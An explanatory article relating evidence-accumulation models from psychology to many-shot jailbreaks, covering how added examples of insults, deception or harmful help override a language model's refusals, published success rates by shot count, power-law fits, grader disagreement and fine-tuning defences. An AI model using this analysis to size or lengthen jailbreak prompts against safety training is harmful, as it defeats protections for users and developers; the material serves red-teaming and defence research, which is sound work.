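# Can evidence-accumulation models predict when many-shot prompts change a language model's behaviour?

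## What are many-shot jailbreaks and accumulator models?

A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt containing many examples of an unwanted behaviour, which lead a language model to continue that behaviour. Without the examples, the model would refuse the same request or answer it politely. Psychologists and neuroscientists use accumulator models to describe how a person or an animal makes a simple choice. In these models, pieces of evidence add up to a running total, which determines the choice. If each example in a prompt works like a piece of evidence, an accumulator model might predict how many examples it takes to change a language model's behaviour.

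Nobody appears to have published a full fit of the drift-diffusion model, the best-known accumulator model, to many-shot jailbreak data. The closest work is *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), which fitted a simpler formula from the same family to open models with seven to nine billion parameters.

### How examples in a prompt change the answer

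A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results add up to 1. The software draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When a chat model declines a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal have a much higher probability at the start of the reply than the tokens that open a compliant answer.

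Developers teach the model that preference after the main training. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the usual procedure as supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations plus reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. Labels in the conversations separate the user's text from the assistant's, and the model learns to treat the two differently. Text under the assistant's label usually shows an assistant that follows instructions and stays within its limits.

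In-context learning also changes the same probabilities. It happens when a model picks up a pattern from its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Ackerman and Panickssery give the standard example: after a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next English word without being told to. Each worked example, a question with its answer, is called a shot, and N is the number of shots. Researchers first demonstrated the ability in GPT-3 in 2020, and for some years a prompt had room for only a few shots. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the amount of text a model could take in grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later.

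By then, a single prompt could hold hundreds of shots. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested prompts in which an assistant repeatedly behaves badly before a new question. In one of the milder tests, they paired harmless questions with insulting replies. Five shots had no effect on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, but 256 consistently made it reply with insults.

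Anil and colleagues suggest that the examples in a many-shot jailbreak override a model's training through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. Their evidence is that performance on harmless tasks improves with N along curves of the same mathematical form. This is suggestive at best, since different processes can produce similar curves. If they are right, though, the problem is hard to fix because training a model to ignore patterns in its prompt would also stop it from learning harmless tasks, such as French translation, from examples.

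Two other accounts go further into how the override happens. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes it from inside the network. Each added harmful example moves the internal representation of the final question further from the region associated with refusal, much as a little fine-tuning would. (The paper calls this movement "drift", which has nothing to do with the drift of an accumulator model.) Bigelow and colleagues work at the level of probabilities. On their view a model learns during its main training a large stock of "concepts", such as the different characters who might be writing a text, and its answer is an average over them:

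p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept) × p(concept | prompt)

Each concept counts in proportion to its probability given the prompt. An insulting character starts with a very small probability in a model trained to be polite, and every insulting reply in the prompt raises it. Bigelow and colleagues call this probability the model's "belief" in the concept, a word that need not mean anything more here. Their account is compatible with the picture of a moving representation, and the two may well describe the same process at different levels. But accumulator models follow from the probability account, because updating a probability becomes addition on the right scale.

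### Log-odds

The right scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other. For a probability p that is

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Log-odds of −3, 0 and 3 correspond to probabilities of about 5%, exactly 50% and about 95%. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 3 adds about 45 percentage points, while raising them from 3 to 6 adds fewer than five, because the probability is already close to 100%. So a quantity that rises steadily in log-odds follows an S-shaped curve in probability.

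Log-odds are also easy to measure in a language model. Bigelow and colleagues mostly used questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", to which the model answers Yes or No. Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their scores. A researcher with access to the scores can therefore subtract the score for No from the score for Yes to get the log-odds, without collecting and counting hundreds of answers.

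### A choice about moving dots

Psychologists usually introduce accumulator models with a motion task. *The Brain Uses Reliability of Stimulus Information when Making Perceptual Decisions* (Bitzer and Kiebel, 2015) describes the common version. A screen shows a cloud of flickering dots. With each new frame, a fraction of them shift together, either left or right, while the others jump to random places. The viewer has to say which way the dots are shifting. The share of dots that move together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty.

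Bitzer and Kiebel reanalysed an earlier experiment in which two monkeys did this task over 15,937 trials. At a coherence of 3.2%, the monkeys chose correctly 63% of the time and took 613 milliseconds on average. At 25.6%, they chose correctly 99% of the time and took 440 milliseconds. A good model should explain with one mechanism why clearer motion made the monkeys both more accurate and faster.

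The drift-diffusion model does so with a single running total. Suppose that evidence for "right" counts as positive and evidence for "left" as negative. At every small step in time the total changes:

new total = old total + drift × length of step + noise

Drift is the average evidence per unit of time. It is large when most dots move together and zero when none do. Noise is the random part of the evidence. It comes from the dots that jump about and from the viewer's nervous system, and it can push the total the wrong way for a while. The total begins at a starting point, midway between the two possible answers unless the viewer already leans towards one. It ends at a bound, the level at which the viewer commits to a choice, and each answer has its own bound. The response time is the time the total takes to reach a bound plus a fixed allowance for seeing the dots and moving the eyes (about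 200 milliseconds in the monkeys).

High coherence means a steep drift, so the total reaches the correct bound quickly and noise is unlikely to carry it to the wrong one. When Bitzer and Kiebel fitted the model to the monkeys' choices and response times, drift rose roughly linearly with coherence. Other changes in the experiment affect other parts of the model. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, found that telling people to be quick or careful changes how much evidence they require, which the model represents as the distance to the bounds. Showing one kind of stimulus more often than the other biases both the starting point and the drift.

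A bias towards one answer can enter an accumulator through its starting point or its drift, and the choices alone may not show which. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) explain in *Diffusion Decision Model* how response times help to separate the two. Moving the starting point noticeably changes even the fastest response times, whereas changing the drift barely affects those and mainly lengthens or shortens the slow ones.

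### From Wald's test to neurons

The idea is older than its use in psychology. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which came out of wartime work on industrial quality control. For example, an inspector who has to decide whether a batch of goods is sound or faulty can test one item at a time. After each item, the inspector calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result would be if the batch were faulty than if it were sound. The inspector adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total and stops as soon as the total passes an upper or a lower bound. To keep both kinds of error at about 5%, the inspector sets the bounds at plus and minus ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, which is close to the log-odds of 3 mentioned above.

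Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. It saves observations by stopping early when the first few are already decisive.

In *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, Ratcliff (1978) applied the scheme to human memory. People in his experiments learned a list and then said whether a test item had been on it. He described comparing the test item with a remembered item as a counter that starts at Z, goes up by one for each feature that matches and goes down by one for each that does not. The comparison ends in a match if the counter reaches A and in a non-match if it reaches zero. For the mathematics, he replaced the counter with its continuous version, the diffusion process, in which the average rate of evidence and its variability can change independently. The theory predicted the whole distribution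 of response times, whereas most rival models of the time made no predictions about it.

Neuroscientists later found brain activity that looked like the running total. *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space* (Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj, 2018) reviews this work. While a monkey watches the dots, certain neurons in its parietal cortex fire faster and faster, and the rise is steeper when the coherence is higher. Just before the monkey responds, they reach about the same rate whatever the coherence was, as expected if a total were reaching a bound. However, monkeys can make these decisions without that part of the cortex. And in mice that ran down a virtual corridor counting visual cues on either side, neurons fired one after another as the evidence built up, rather than each rising steadily as the simple account predicts. So the model can describe the choices well even though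 the mechanism behind them is disputed. Similarly, a formula could easily predict a language model's answers even if no single quantity inside the network tracks the accumulated evidence.

### Why the sum is Bayesian updating

Wald's running total has a second reading, which ties it to the account of belief that Bigelow and colleagues give. Bayes' rule says how to revise the odds between two hypotheses, R and L, when new data arrive: multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio of the data. With several independent observations one multiplies by each ratio in turn. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as Howard and colleagues write it out:

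log-odds after t observations = log-odds before any + Σ ln[ p(dᵢ | R) / p(dᵢ | L) ]

where dᵢ is the i-th observation and the sum runs from 1 to t. Every part of the drift-diffusion model now has a meaning in probability. The starting point is the prior log-odds, the drift is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation, and the bound is the degree of certainty at which the decision maker stops.

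Suppose the prior odds of R are 1 to 20, and each observation is twice as probable under R as under L. Each observation then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log odds of R.

| Observations | Odds of R | Log-odds | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 20 | −3.00 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 to 20 | −1.61 | 17% |
| 4 | 16 to 20 | −0.22 | 44% |
| 5 | 32 to 20 | 0.47 | 62% |
| 7 | 128 to 20 | 1.86 | 86% |
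| 9 | 512 to 20 | 3.24 | 96% |

The fifth observation adds exactly as much evidence as the first, yet the first moved the probability by about four percentage points and the fifth by seventeen. Equal steps of evidence can therefore produce a change that looks sudden.

### From dots to shots

Bigelow and colleagues apply this sum to prompts. R becomes the unwanted character, L becomes everything else, and the observations are the shots. The whole proposed correspondence looks like this:

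| Part of the model | Moving dots | Many-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Piece of evidence | Motion seen in one instant | One shot |
| Starting point | Lean to left or right before the dots appear | Log-odds of the behaviour with no shots, usually well below 0 |
| Drift | Average evidence per instant | Average rise in log-odds per shot |
| Noise | Random dots, noisy neurons | Differences between one shot and another |
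| Bound | Total at which the viewer commits | Log-odds of 0 |
| Response time | Milliseconds until the answer | None; the nearest thing is a count of shots |

The model's initial reluctance is thus a low starting point, and its behaviour changes when the total rises above 0. The threshold N\* is the number of shots at which this happens and the behaviour becomes as likely as not. Placing the bound at 0 is partly a convention. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026), a review of accumulator models of traffic behaviour, points out that with only one bound, a shifted starting point looks the same as a shifted bound, because only the distance between them affects the outcome. Greater reluctance can therefore be described as either a lower starting point or a higher bound.

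Some of the correspondence is fairly literal. A language model has measurable log-odds before the first shot, and they move as shots arrive. But the equal steps are an idealisation. To match models' behaviour, Bigelow and colleagues had to let later shots add less than earlier ones, which the plain sum over independent observations does not allow.

The noise in an accumulator model has only a loose counterpart in a language model. A monkey shown equally hard displays goes left on some trials and right on others, and its 63% is a frequency over many trials. A language model given the same prompt twice computes essentially the same probabilities, and chance enters only when the software draws a token from them. Different prompts with the same N do give different probabilities, so the evidence has some randomness. But the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fit has no term for this randomness,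 and all the shots in their prompts favour the same behaviour, so in that respect the formula is closer to the table of odds above than to a diffusion.

The analogy does not extend to response time. When a researcher reads the probabilities of Yes and No at the end of a prompt, the model has done one pass of computation, with the same number of stages whether the answer is close or certain. A longer prompt takes longer to process, but the researcher chose its length. N\* may resemble a decision time measured in shots instead of milliseconds, but finding it requires testing many separate prompts to see where the curve crosses 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery built their test prompts so that each contained the previous one plus further shots, so the results for one question can at least be read like the path of one running total. The lack of response times is still a serious loss, because Ratcliff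 and colleagues count the shape of the response-time distribution among the strongest tests of the diffusion model.

A language model also does not choose when to stop reading. Wald's inspector stops testing items once the total is high enough, but the model processes every shot in the prompt and answers when the prompt ends. Statisticians would call this a fixed-sample test, in which the experimenter sets how much evidence comes before the answer, so the proof by Wald and Wolfowitz does not apply. Psychology has a close parallel in the response-signal task, where people watch a stimulus until a signal tells them to answer, usually within 200 to 300 milliseconds. Ratcliff and colleagues treat the answers as a mixture of two kinds of trial. On some trials, the total had reached a bound before the signal came, and the person was waiting to report a choice. On the others, the total had not reached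 a bound, and the person either used the partial total or guessed. The researchers could not tell which by fitting the model.

The word "bound" tends to obscure whether later evidence can reverse a language model's choice. In the standard diffusion model, both bounds are absorbing, meaning that later evidence cannot undo the choice. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, log-odds of 0 is only a threshold, so a total that has crossed it can in principle cross back if evidence of the opposite kind follows.

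## How does behaviour change as examples are added?

The best-known measurements come from Anil and colleagues, who in 2024 tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and, above all, Claude 2.0. Newer models have long since replaced all five, but this is probably still the fullest set of published curves, with up to 256 shots in a prompt. An accumulator model of many-shot jailbreaks has to fit them.

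Some of their questions were requests for help with something harmful, such as a disinformation campaign. Others were the harmless questions meant to draw insults. The rest were yes/no questions that tested the model's own personality for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism.

The insults came quickly. Claude 2.0 gave them more than half the time after about 8 shots, though it took 256 to pass 90%. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the unwanted answer almost every time once the prompt held more than 128 shots. The harmful requests took longer, as these percentages of harmful answers from Claude 2.0 show:

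| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The threshold N\* differs between behaviours within the same model. For Claude 2.0 it was about 8 shots for insults, a little under 128 for deception and above 205 for violence.

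Converting the deception column to log-odds gives −2.8 at 16 shots, −1.5 at 32, −0.5 at 64, 0.0 at 128 and 1.0 at 205. The log-odds rose by 1.3 over the 16 shots from 16 to 32, but by only 0.6 over the 64 shots from 64 to 128. This is arithmetic on noisy published percentages, not a fit that Anil and colleagues report. Still, the pattern agrees with the shrinking steps that Bigelow and colleagues found on other models.

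### The power law

Counting harmful answers works badly when they are rare. If a model gives none in a few hundred attempts, the true probability could be one in a thousand or one in a million. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a specified answer. The NLL is lower when the answer is more likely. A probability of 50% corresponds to an NLL of 0.69, one in a thousand to 6.9 and one in a million to 13.8.

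On all three kinds of question, the average NLL of the unwanted answer followed a power law:

NLL = C × N^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that it approaches but never reaches. (Bigelow and colleagues use the letter α for something else.) If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln NLL = ln C − α ln N

which is a straight line when ln NLL is plotted against ln N. Its intercept is ln C and its slope is −α. Each doubling of N multiplies the NLL by the same factor, 2^(−α).

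Anil and colleagues plot their fitted lines but do not list the exponents. They do report that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents on many tasks, so these models needed fewer shots to reach a given probability.

The power law cannot hold at zero shots, where it would make the NLL infinite and the behaviour's probability zero. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues try a "bounded" version that replaces the number of shots, N, with 1 + N/n₀, where n₀ is a fitted constant. This curve stays nearly flat until N is comparable to n₀, then approaches the power law. It fit the psychopathy answers well even at small N, although Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameter may be the reason.

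### One data set, two shapes

Anil and colleagues plotted the psychopathy results both ways. As NLL on logarithmic axes, each model's results settle onto a straight line once there are enough shots. As percentages, they climb to nearly 100%. For a yes/no question, the two plots are linked by the definition of NLL. With K at zero,

p = exp(−C × N^(−α))

Here is an invented example with C = 8 and α = 1:

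| Shots | NLL | log₂ NLL | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 37% |
| 16 | 0.5 | −1 | 61% |
| 32 | 0.25 | −2 | 78% |
| 64 | 0.125 | −3 | 88% |
| 128 | 0.0625 | −4 | 94% |

The third column falls by exactly 1 each time the number of shots doubles, which gives the straight line. The S-curve appears in the fourth column, which starts flat, rises steeply between 4 and 16 shots, and then flattens again.

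A threshold follows from the same formula. The behaviour is as likely as not when the NLL equals ln 2, so

N\* = ( C / (ln 2 − K) )^(1/α)

or 11.5 shots in the example. If K is ln 2 or more, the threshold never comes. This is a derivation from the power law, not a result in the paper, and it is only approximate for real data. Anil and colleagues average the NLL over many questions, and the probability that corresponds to an average NLL is never higher than the average probability. The measured rate can therefore cross 50% somewhat earlier than the formula implies.

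This imaginary model's NLL halves with every doubling of the number of shots, so nothing special happens between 4 and 16. The curve looks steep there because each halving changes the probability most in the middle of its range, as equal steps in log-odds do. The logarithmic axis also affects the curve's shape, since it gives the single shot between 1 and 2 as much width as the 64 shots between 64 and 128. On an ordinary axis, the same curve rises quickly to 67% by the twentieth shot and then slowly approaches 100%.

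The way a model's answers are generated can sharpen the change further. Some experimenters always select the most probable token, so the answer flips from No to Yes when the probability of Yes passes 50%, even if one more shot raised it only from 49% to 51%. However, a smooth average does not prove that the change is gradual. If the model switched abruptly on each question, but at a different number of shots, the average over all the questions would still be smooth.

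Averaging evidence, rather than adding it up, can also produce a power law. Anil and colleagues work through a toy model in which one attention head, a component that moves information from one place in the text to another, averages the information from each shot. The average becomes less noisy as the number of shots, N, grows. The expected probability of the unwanted answer therefore approaches its limit, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. They did not test whether real models work this way.

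Could a close enough look at the curves settle which formula is right? Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried this with seven Gemma and Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. They compared the power law, its bounded version, a logistic curve in ln N and a law that they derived from Bayes' rule. The Bayesian law is once more an accumulator with equal steps, this time for weighing up tasks instead of characters. With two tasks, the log-odds of the unwanted one come to

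ln(prior odds) + N × k × ln(P₊ / P₋)

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a typical shot under the unwanted task and under the alternative, and k allows for shots being more or less informative.

All four laws fitted about equally well. Their typical errors, averaged over the seven models, were between 16% and 17% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The errors differed more in a harder test, in which Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest. This test used small models trained on artificial data. The Bayesian law had the smallest error, at 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law, 8.1% for the logistic curve and 11.4% for the bounded power law. Anyone who wants to forecast N\* from a few shots needs this kind of test on real jailbreak data.

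### Yes/no questions and free answers

When the model writes its answer freely, NLL no longer gives the probability of the behaviour. For a yes/no question, the specified answer is a single token, so its NLL gives that probability directly. For a harmful request, the specified answer is one particular text, and Anil and colleagues add up the NLL of all its tokens. On their plot for the harmful requests, the axis runs from about 400 to 560. An NLL of 400 means a probability of about 10^(−174), yet with 64 shots Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers about a third of the time in three of the four categories. Both figures can be right because a harmful answer can be worded in a great many ways, and the chance of any one exact wording is tiny. An NLL of ln 2 therefore no longer marks the threshold, and to find N\* for free answers, someone has to read them and decide which are harmful.

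Another language model usually does the grading. Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 to grade responses to the harmful requests, and it agreed with about 98% of 2,000 labels assigned by hand. Other graders may be much less reliable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) graded the results of eight jailbreak methods on three open models in several ways. One type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword search, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that followed a detailed scoring guide. The choice of grader can therefore also move N\* a long way or make it disappear. This makes yes/no questions a fairer test of an accumulator model, although they are further from the harm that people worry about.

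### What training does to the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law during a model's supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, so the unwanted answer became less likely at any given N, but neither reduced the exponent. They then trained directly on many-shot jailbreaks of up to ten shots, demonstrating or rewarding harmless replies, and got the same result in tests with up to 30 shots.

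Anil and colleagues concluded that a long enough prompt would still succeed, because the number of shots needed stays finite unless training brings α down to zero or raises the floor K. With K at zero, bringing the NLL down to some level L takes (C/L)^(1/α) shots. Training that doubles C multiplies this number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 if α is 0.5 and about 1,000 if α is 0.1. The researchers accept that such an increase might be enough to protect a model with a short context window.

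In accumulator terms, this looks like a lower starting point with the drift unchanged. The comparison is loose because the intercept comes from a plot of log NLL, not log-odds. Arora and colleagues make it more directly by fitting their Bayesian law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training. The training lowered the prior probability of the unwanted behaviours, but with enough shots the posterior probability of the unwanted task still came close to 1.

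Ackerman and Panickssery reached a different conclusion. They also found the power law in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, but fine-tuning on many-shot jailbreaks with appropriate final replies flattened its slope. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001 per doubling of N, so there was no longer any decline. One likely reason for the different result is that their training prompts had between 8 and 65 shots, which covered nearly the whole range they later tested (up to 48), whereas Anil and colleagues trained on short prompts and tested on longer ones. If so, the slope might not stay flat far beyond 65 shots, but the model's context window was too short to test this.

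Ackerman and Panickssery also used the power law to forecast a threshold. On one set of harmful questions, the original model seemed to start giving harmful answers when the average NLL per token fell to about 1.0. They extended the fine-tuned model's line and expected it to reach that level at around 256 shots, which would take about four times as much text as the model could read. The forecast is very sensitive to the slope, which they give as −0.011 ± 0.002. If the intercept stays fixed, that margin alone puts the crossing anywhere from about 200 to 2,200 shots, so a line that fits the measured points well can still predict N\* poorly.

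### Newer models

Bigelow and colleagues saw S-curves again in three small models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), but no shot-by-shot curve of a classic many-shot jailbreak appears to be public for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Developers' safety reports, called system cards, tend to cover other tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives each model one score on a collection of known jailbreaks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers single harmful requests and conversations of several turns.

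The closest test from a large developer used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured many-shot prompt length in tokens, not shots. On a standard set of harmful requests, fewer than 5% of the attempts succeeded. In arithmetic tasks, where the examples pushed the model towards a wrong answer, longer prompts succeeded more often, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Because the threshold also depends on how long the model reasons, a curve in N alone cannot describe such a model.

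The number of examples, N, may not be the right quantity to plot. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that attack success depended more on the total length of the prompt than on the number of examples in it. An accumulator that counts each example as one unit of evidence would predict the opposite.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results by number of examples. It tests whether examples of bad advice on one subject, such as reckless investing, make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is a broader effect than a jailbreak. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no effect. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect, even with 128 examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro did show one. With eight examples, human graders judged 31.3% of a sample of its answers to be misaligned, compared with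 the 27.5% that a model grader found. But the effect on Gemini was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, as it refused more often. If every example adds evidence in the same direction, the total can grow more slowly but cannot fall. To fit Gemini's results, an accumulator model would therefore need a second source of evidence that grows with the prompt and favours refusal.

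## What would a drift-diffusion model predict for a prompt of fixed length?

A many-shot prompt contains a fixed number of examples, so it needs a different formula from the motion task, where the viewer decides when to answer. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues derive both formulas in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006). They call the fixed-sample case "interrogation" and the other "free response", and the formula for interrogation is simpler.

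The formulas are standard, but their application to shots and all the numbers calculated from them are derivations, not experimental findings.

### The fixed-sample formula

Let the total start at z, which is below 0 for a model that would normally refuse. Each shot adds v on average. Some shots add more than others, and s is the standard deviation of this variation. After N shots, the average total is z + vN. If the shots vary independently, their variances add up to s²N, so the standard deviation of the total is s√N. The behaviour appears if the total is above 0 when the prompt ends, and for bell-shaped noise the probability of this is

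P(N) = Φ( (z + vN) / (s√N) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−3) is about 0.1%. Statisticians call x the probit of the probability. Like log-odds, it is 0 at even odds and has no upper or lower limit.

Suppose z = −8, v = 0.5 and s = 1. After 4 shots, the average total is −6 and its standard deviation is 2. The total would have to be three standard deviations above its average to pass 0, so the probability is about 0.001. After 16 shots, the average is 0 and the probability is 0.50. After 64 shots, the average is 24, three standard deviations above 0, and the probability is about 0.999.

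The threshold is where the average total reaches 0:

N\* = −z / v

The formula for the threshold does not include the noise s, so more noise makes the curve shallower on both sides of the threshold but does not move it.

Choices alone do not determine all three parameters. Doubling z, v and s together leaves the formula's result unchanged, so an experiment can only measure the ratios z/s and v/s. Bogacz and colleagues note that the same rescaling is possible in all the models they review. Researchers usually fix the noise at 1 to resolve this, and *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a paper on fitting the model, does the same.

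If the diffusion model's assumptions hold, there is no better way to use a fixed amount of evidence. Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that when the number of observations is fixed and both hypotheses are equally likely, choosing the one with the higher likelihood gives the fewest errors. Bogacz and colleagues show that the diffusion model makes this choice under interrogation, and that with a suitable starting point it also gives the fewest errors when the hypotheses are not equally likely. The values in the example describe such an ideal observer. When the total is measured in log-odds and the evidence is normally distributed, the variance per observation has to be twice the drift, as it is here (1 and 0.5). The starting point of −8 then means a prior probability of about 0.03%.

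### The two ends of the curve

With no shots there is no noise, so the total is exactly z. The formula then predicts that a model never shows the behaviour if z is below 0 and always shows it if z is above 0. But real models often have a small chance of showing an unwanted behaviour without any examples.

Psychologists have a remedy, which is to let the starting point vary from trial to trial. In people, according to Bogacz and colleagues, this may reflect the influence of recent trials, or noise that the viewer begins to accumulate before the stimulus appears. They use a flat distribution of starting points. A bell-shaped one with standard deviation η gives a neater result:

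P(N) = Φ( (z + vN) / √(η² + s²N) )

Setting η = 4 in the example raises the probability from 0 to 2.3% at zero shots and from 0.1% to 9% at 4 shots. The threshold stays at 16.

The drift can also vary across prompts, with standard deviation σ, which adds σ²N² to the variance under the square root. This term eventually outgrows the others, so the curve levels off at Φ(v/σ) instead of approaching 100%. If σ is 0.25 and the starting point is fixed, the probability is only 91% at 64 shots and never exceeds 97.7%. On the remaining 2.3% of prompts, the drift is negative, and adding examples makes the behaviour less likely.

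Researchers added variability in the drift and in the starting point to the model to explain response times. Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli*, note that the simple model with an unbiased start predicts the same distribution of times for errors as for correct answers, which experiments contradict. Varying the drift makes errors slower, and varying the starting point makes them faster. A prompt of fixed length has no response times, but the two additions would still affect the curve, one at each end.

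### A rough check against Claude 2.0

The basic formula has a convenient rearrangement:

√N × probit of P(N) = z/s + (v/s) × N

If the equation holds, plotting its left side against N gives a straight line. In a quick check against the percentages that Anil and colleagues published for Claude 2.0, a line with z/s = −7.3 and v/s = 0.073 runs close to the points for deception, and a line with z/s = −11.2 and v/s = 0.036 runs close to those for violence.

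| Shots | Deception, measured | Deception, formula | Violence, measured | Violence, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 37.1% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 70.4% | 39.1% | 39.5% |

This is surprisingly good for a model with two parameters and a constant drift. The log-odds of deception rise less with each additional shot. In the diffusion formula, this happens only because the noise grows too, since every shot adds the same amount of evidence on average. So a flattening curve of averages does not show that later examples count for less. In the model of Bigelow and colleagues, the curve flattens because later shots add less evidence. A researcher could decide between the two explanations by averaging the log-odds of many separate prompts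 at each N. If the drift is constant, this average should rise in a straight line.

The check is weak because it is a fit by hand to a few published percentages, and Arora and colleagues found that quite different formulas can fit such curves about equally well. It also fails for discrimination, where a line through the results at 64 and 128 shots predicts 83% at 205 shots, but Claude 2.0 gave 68%. For deception at a single shot, the formula gives a probability below one in a trillion, but the measured rate was 0.4%. Variation in the starting point could explain that difference, but so could one or two mistakes by the grader. The fit for violence implies a threshold of about 310 shots, which is beyond the longest prompt in that test.

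### If the first crossing is final

The fixed-sample formula looks only at where the total ends up. A total that rose above 0 after ten shots and then fell back counts as a refusal. With an absorbing bound it would count as the behaviour, because the first crossing settles the matter. If the bound lies a distance d above the starting point, the probability that the total has reached it by N is

Φ( (vN − d) / (s√N) ) + exp(2vd/s²) × Φ( (−vN − d) / (s√N) )

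The first term is the fixed-sample formula again, with d = −z, and covers totals that end above the bound. The second covers those that reached the bound earlier but end below it. When there is no drift, the two terms are equal by a symmetry argument called the reflection principle. Once a path touches the bound, it is as likely to finish above as below, so every path that finishes above has an equally likely mirror image that finishes below. With an upward drift, the mirror images are less likely, and the exponential factor adjusts for this.

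In the example, d is 8 and the two rules give these probabilities:

| Shots | Total above 0 at the end | Bound reached at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

The absorbing bound lowers the threshold from 16 shots to about 14. Even this overstates the difference, because the formula treats evidence as arriving continuously and so includes crossings partway through a shot. If the total can only cross at the end of a shot, the probability at N = 16 is between 0.50 and 0.59.

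It would be very hard to tell from a curve which of the two rules produced it. Nobody knows d in advance, and moving the absorbing bound from 8 to 9 brings its curve to within 2.3 percentage points of the fixed-sample curve at all five shot counts in the table. Adding examples of the opposite behaviour after the crossing would be a more direct test. An absorbing bound also needs some explanation for a language model, because the model has every earlier shot available when it answers, and nothing obvious in the procedure marks when it became committed.

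### Why the two-bound formula does not apply

The best-known formula of the drift-diffusion model describes a race between two absorbing bounds. Let the bound for the behaviour lie a distance d above the starting point and a bound for refusal lie a distance c below it. The probability of reaching the upper bound first is

( 1 − exp(−2vc/s²) ) / ( 1 − exp(−2v(c + d)/s²) )

If both bounds are at the same distance B, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−2vB/s²)), which matches the error rate that Bogacz and colleagues give.

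N does not appear anywhere in this formula. In a free-response task, the viewer goes on collecting evidence, in the words of Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, "until there is sufficient net evidence". The amount of evidence differs from trial to trial and, like the choice itself, is a result of the process. The model predicts its average:

average number of samples = ( d × P − c × (1 − P) ) / v

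where P is the probability of reaching the upper bound. With v = 0.5, s = 1, d = 8 and c = 2, the total reaches the upper bound first 86% of the time, and the race lasts 13.3 samples on average. In the other 14% of cases the total hits the refusal bound, and no further evidence can change the answer.

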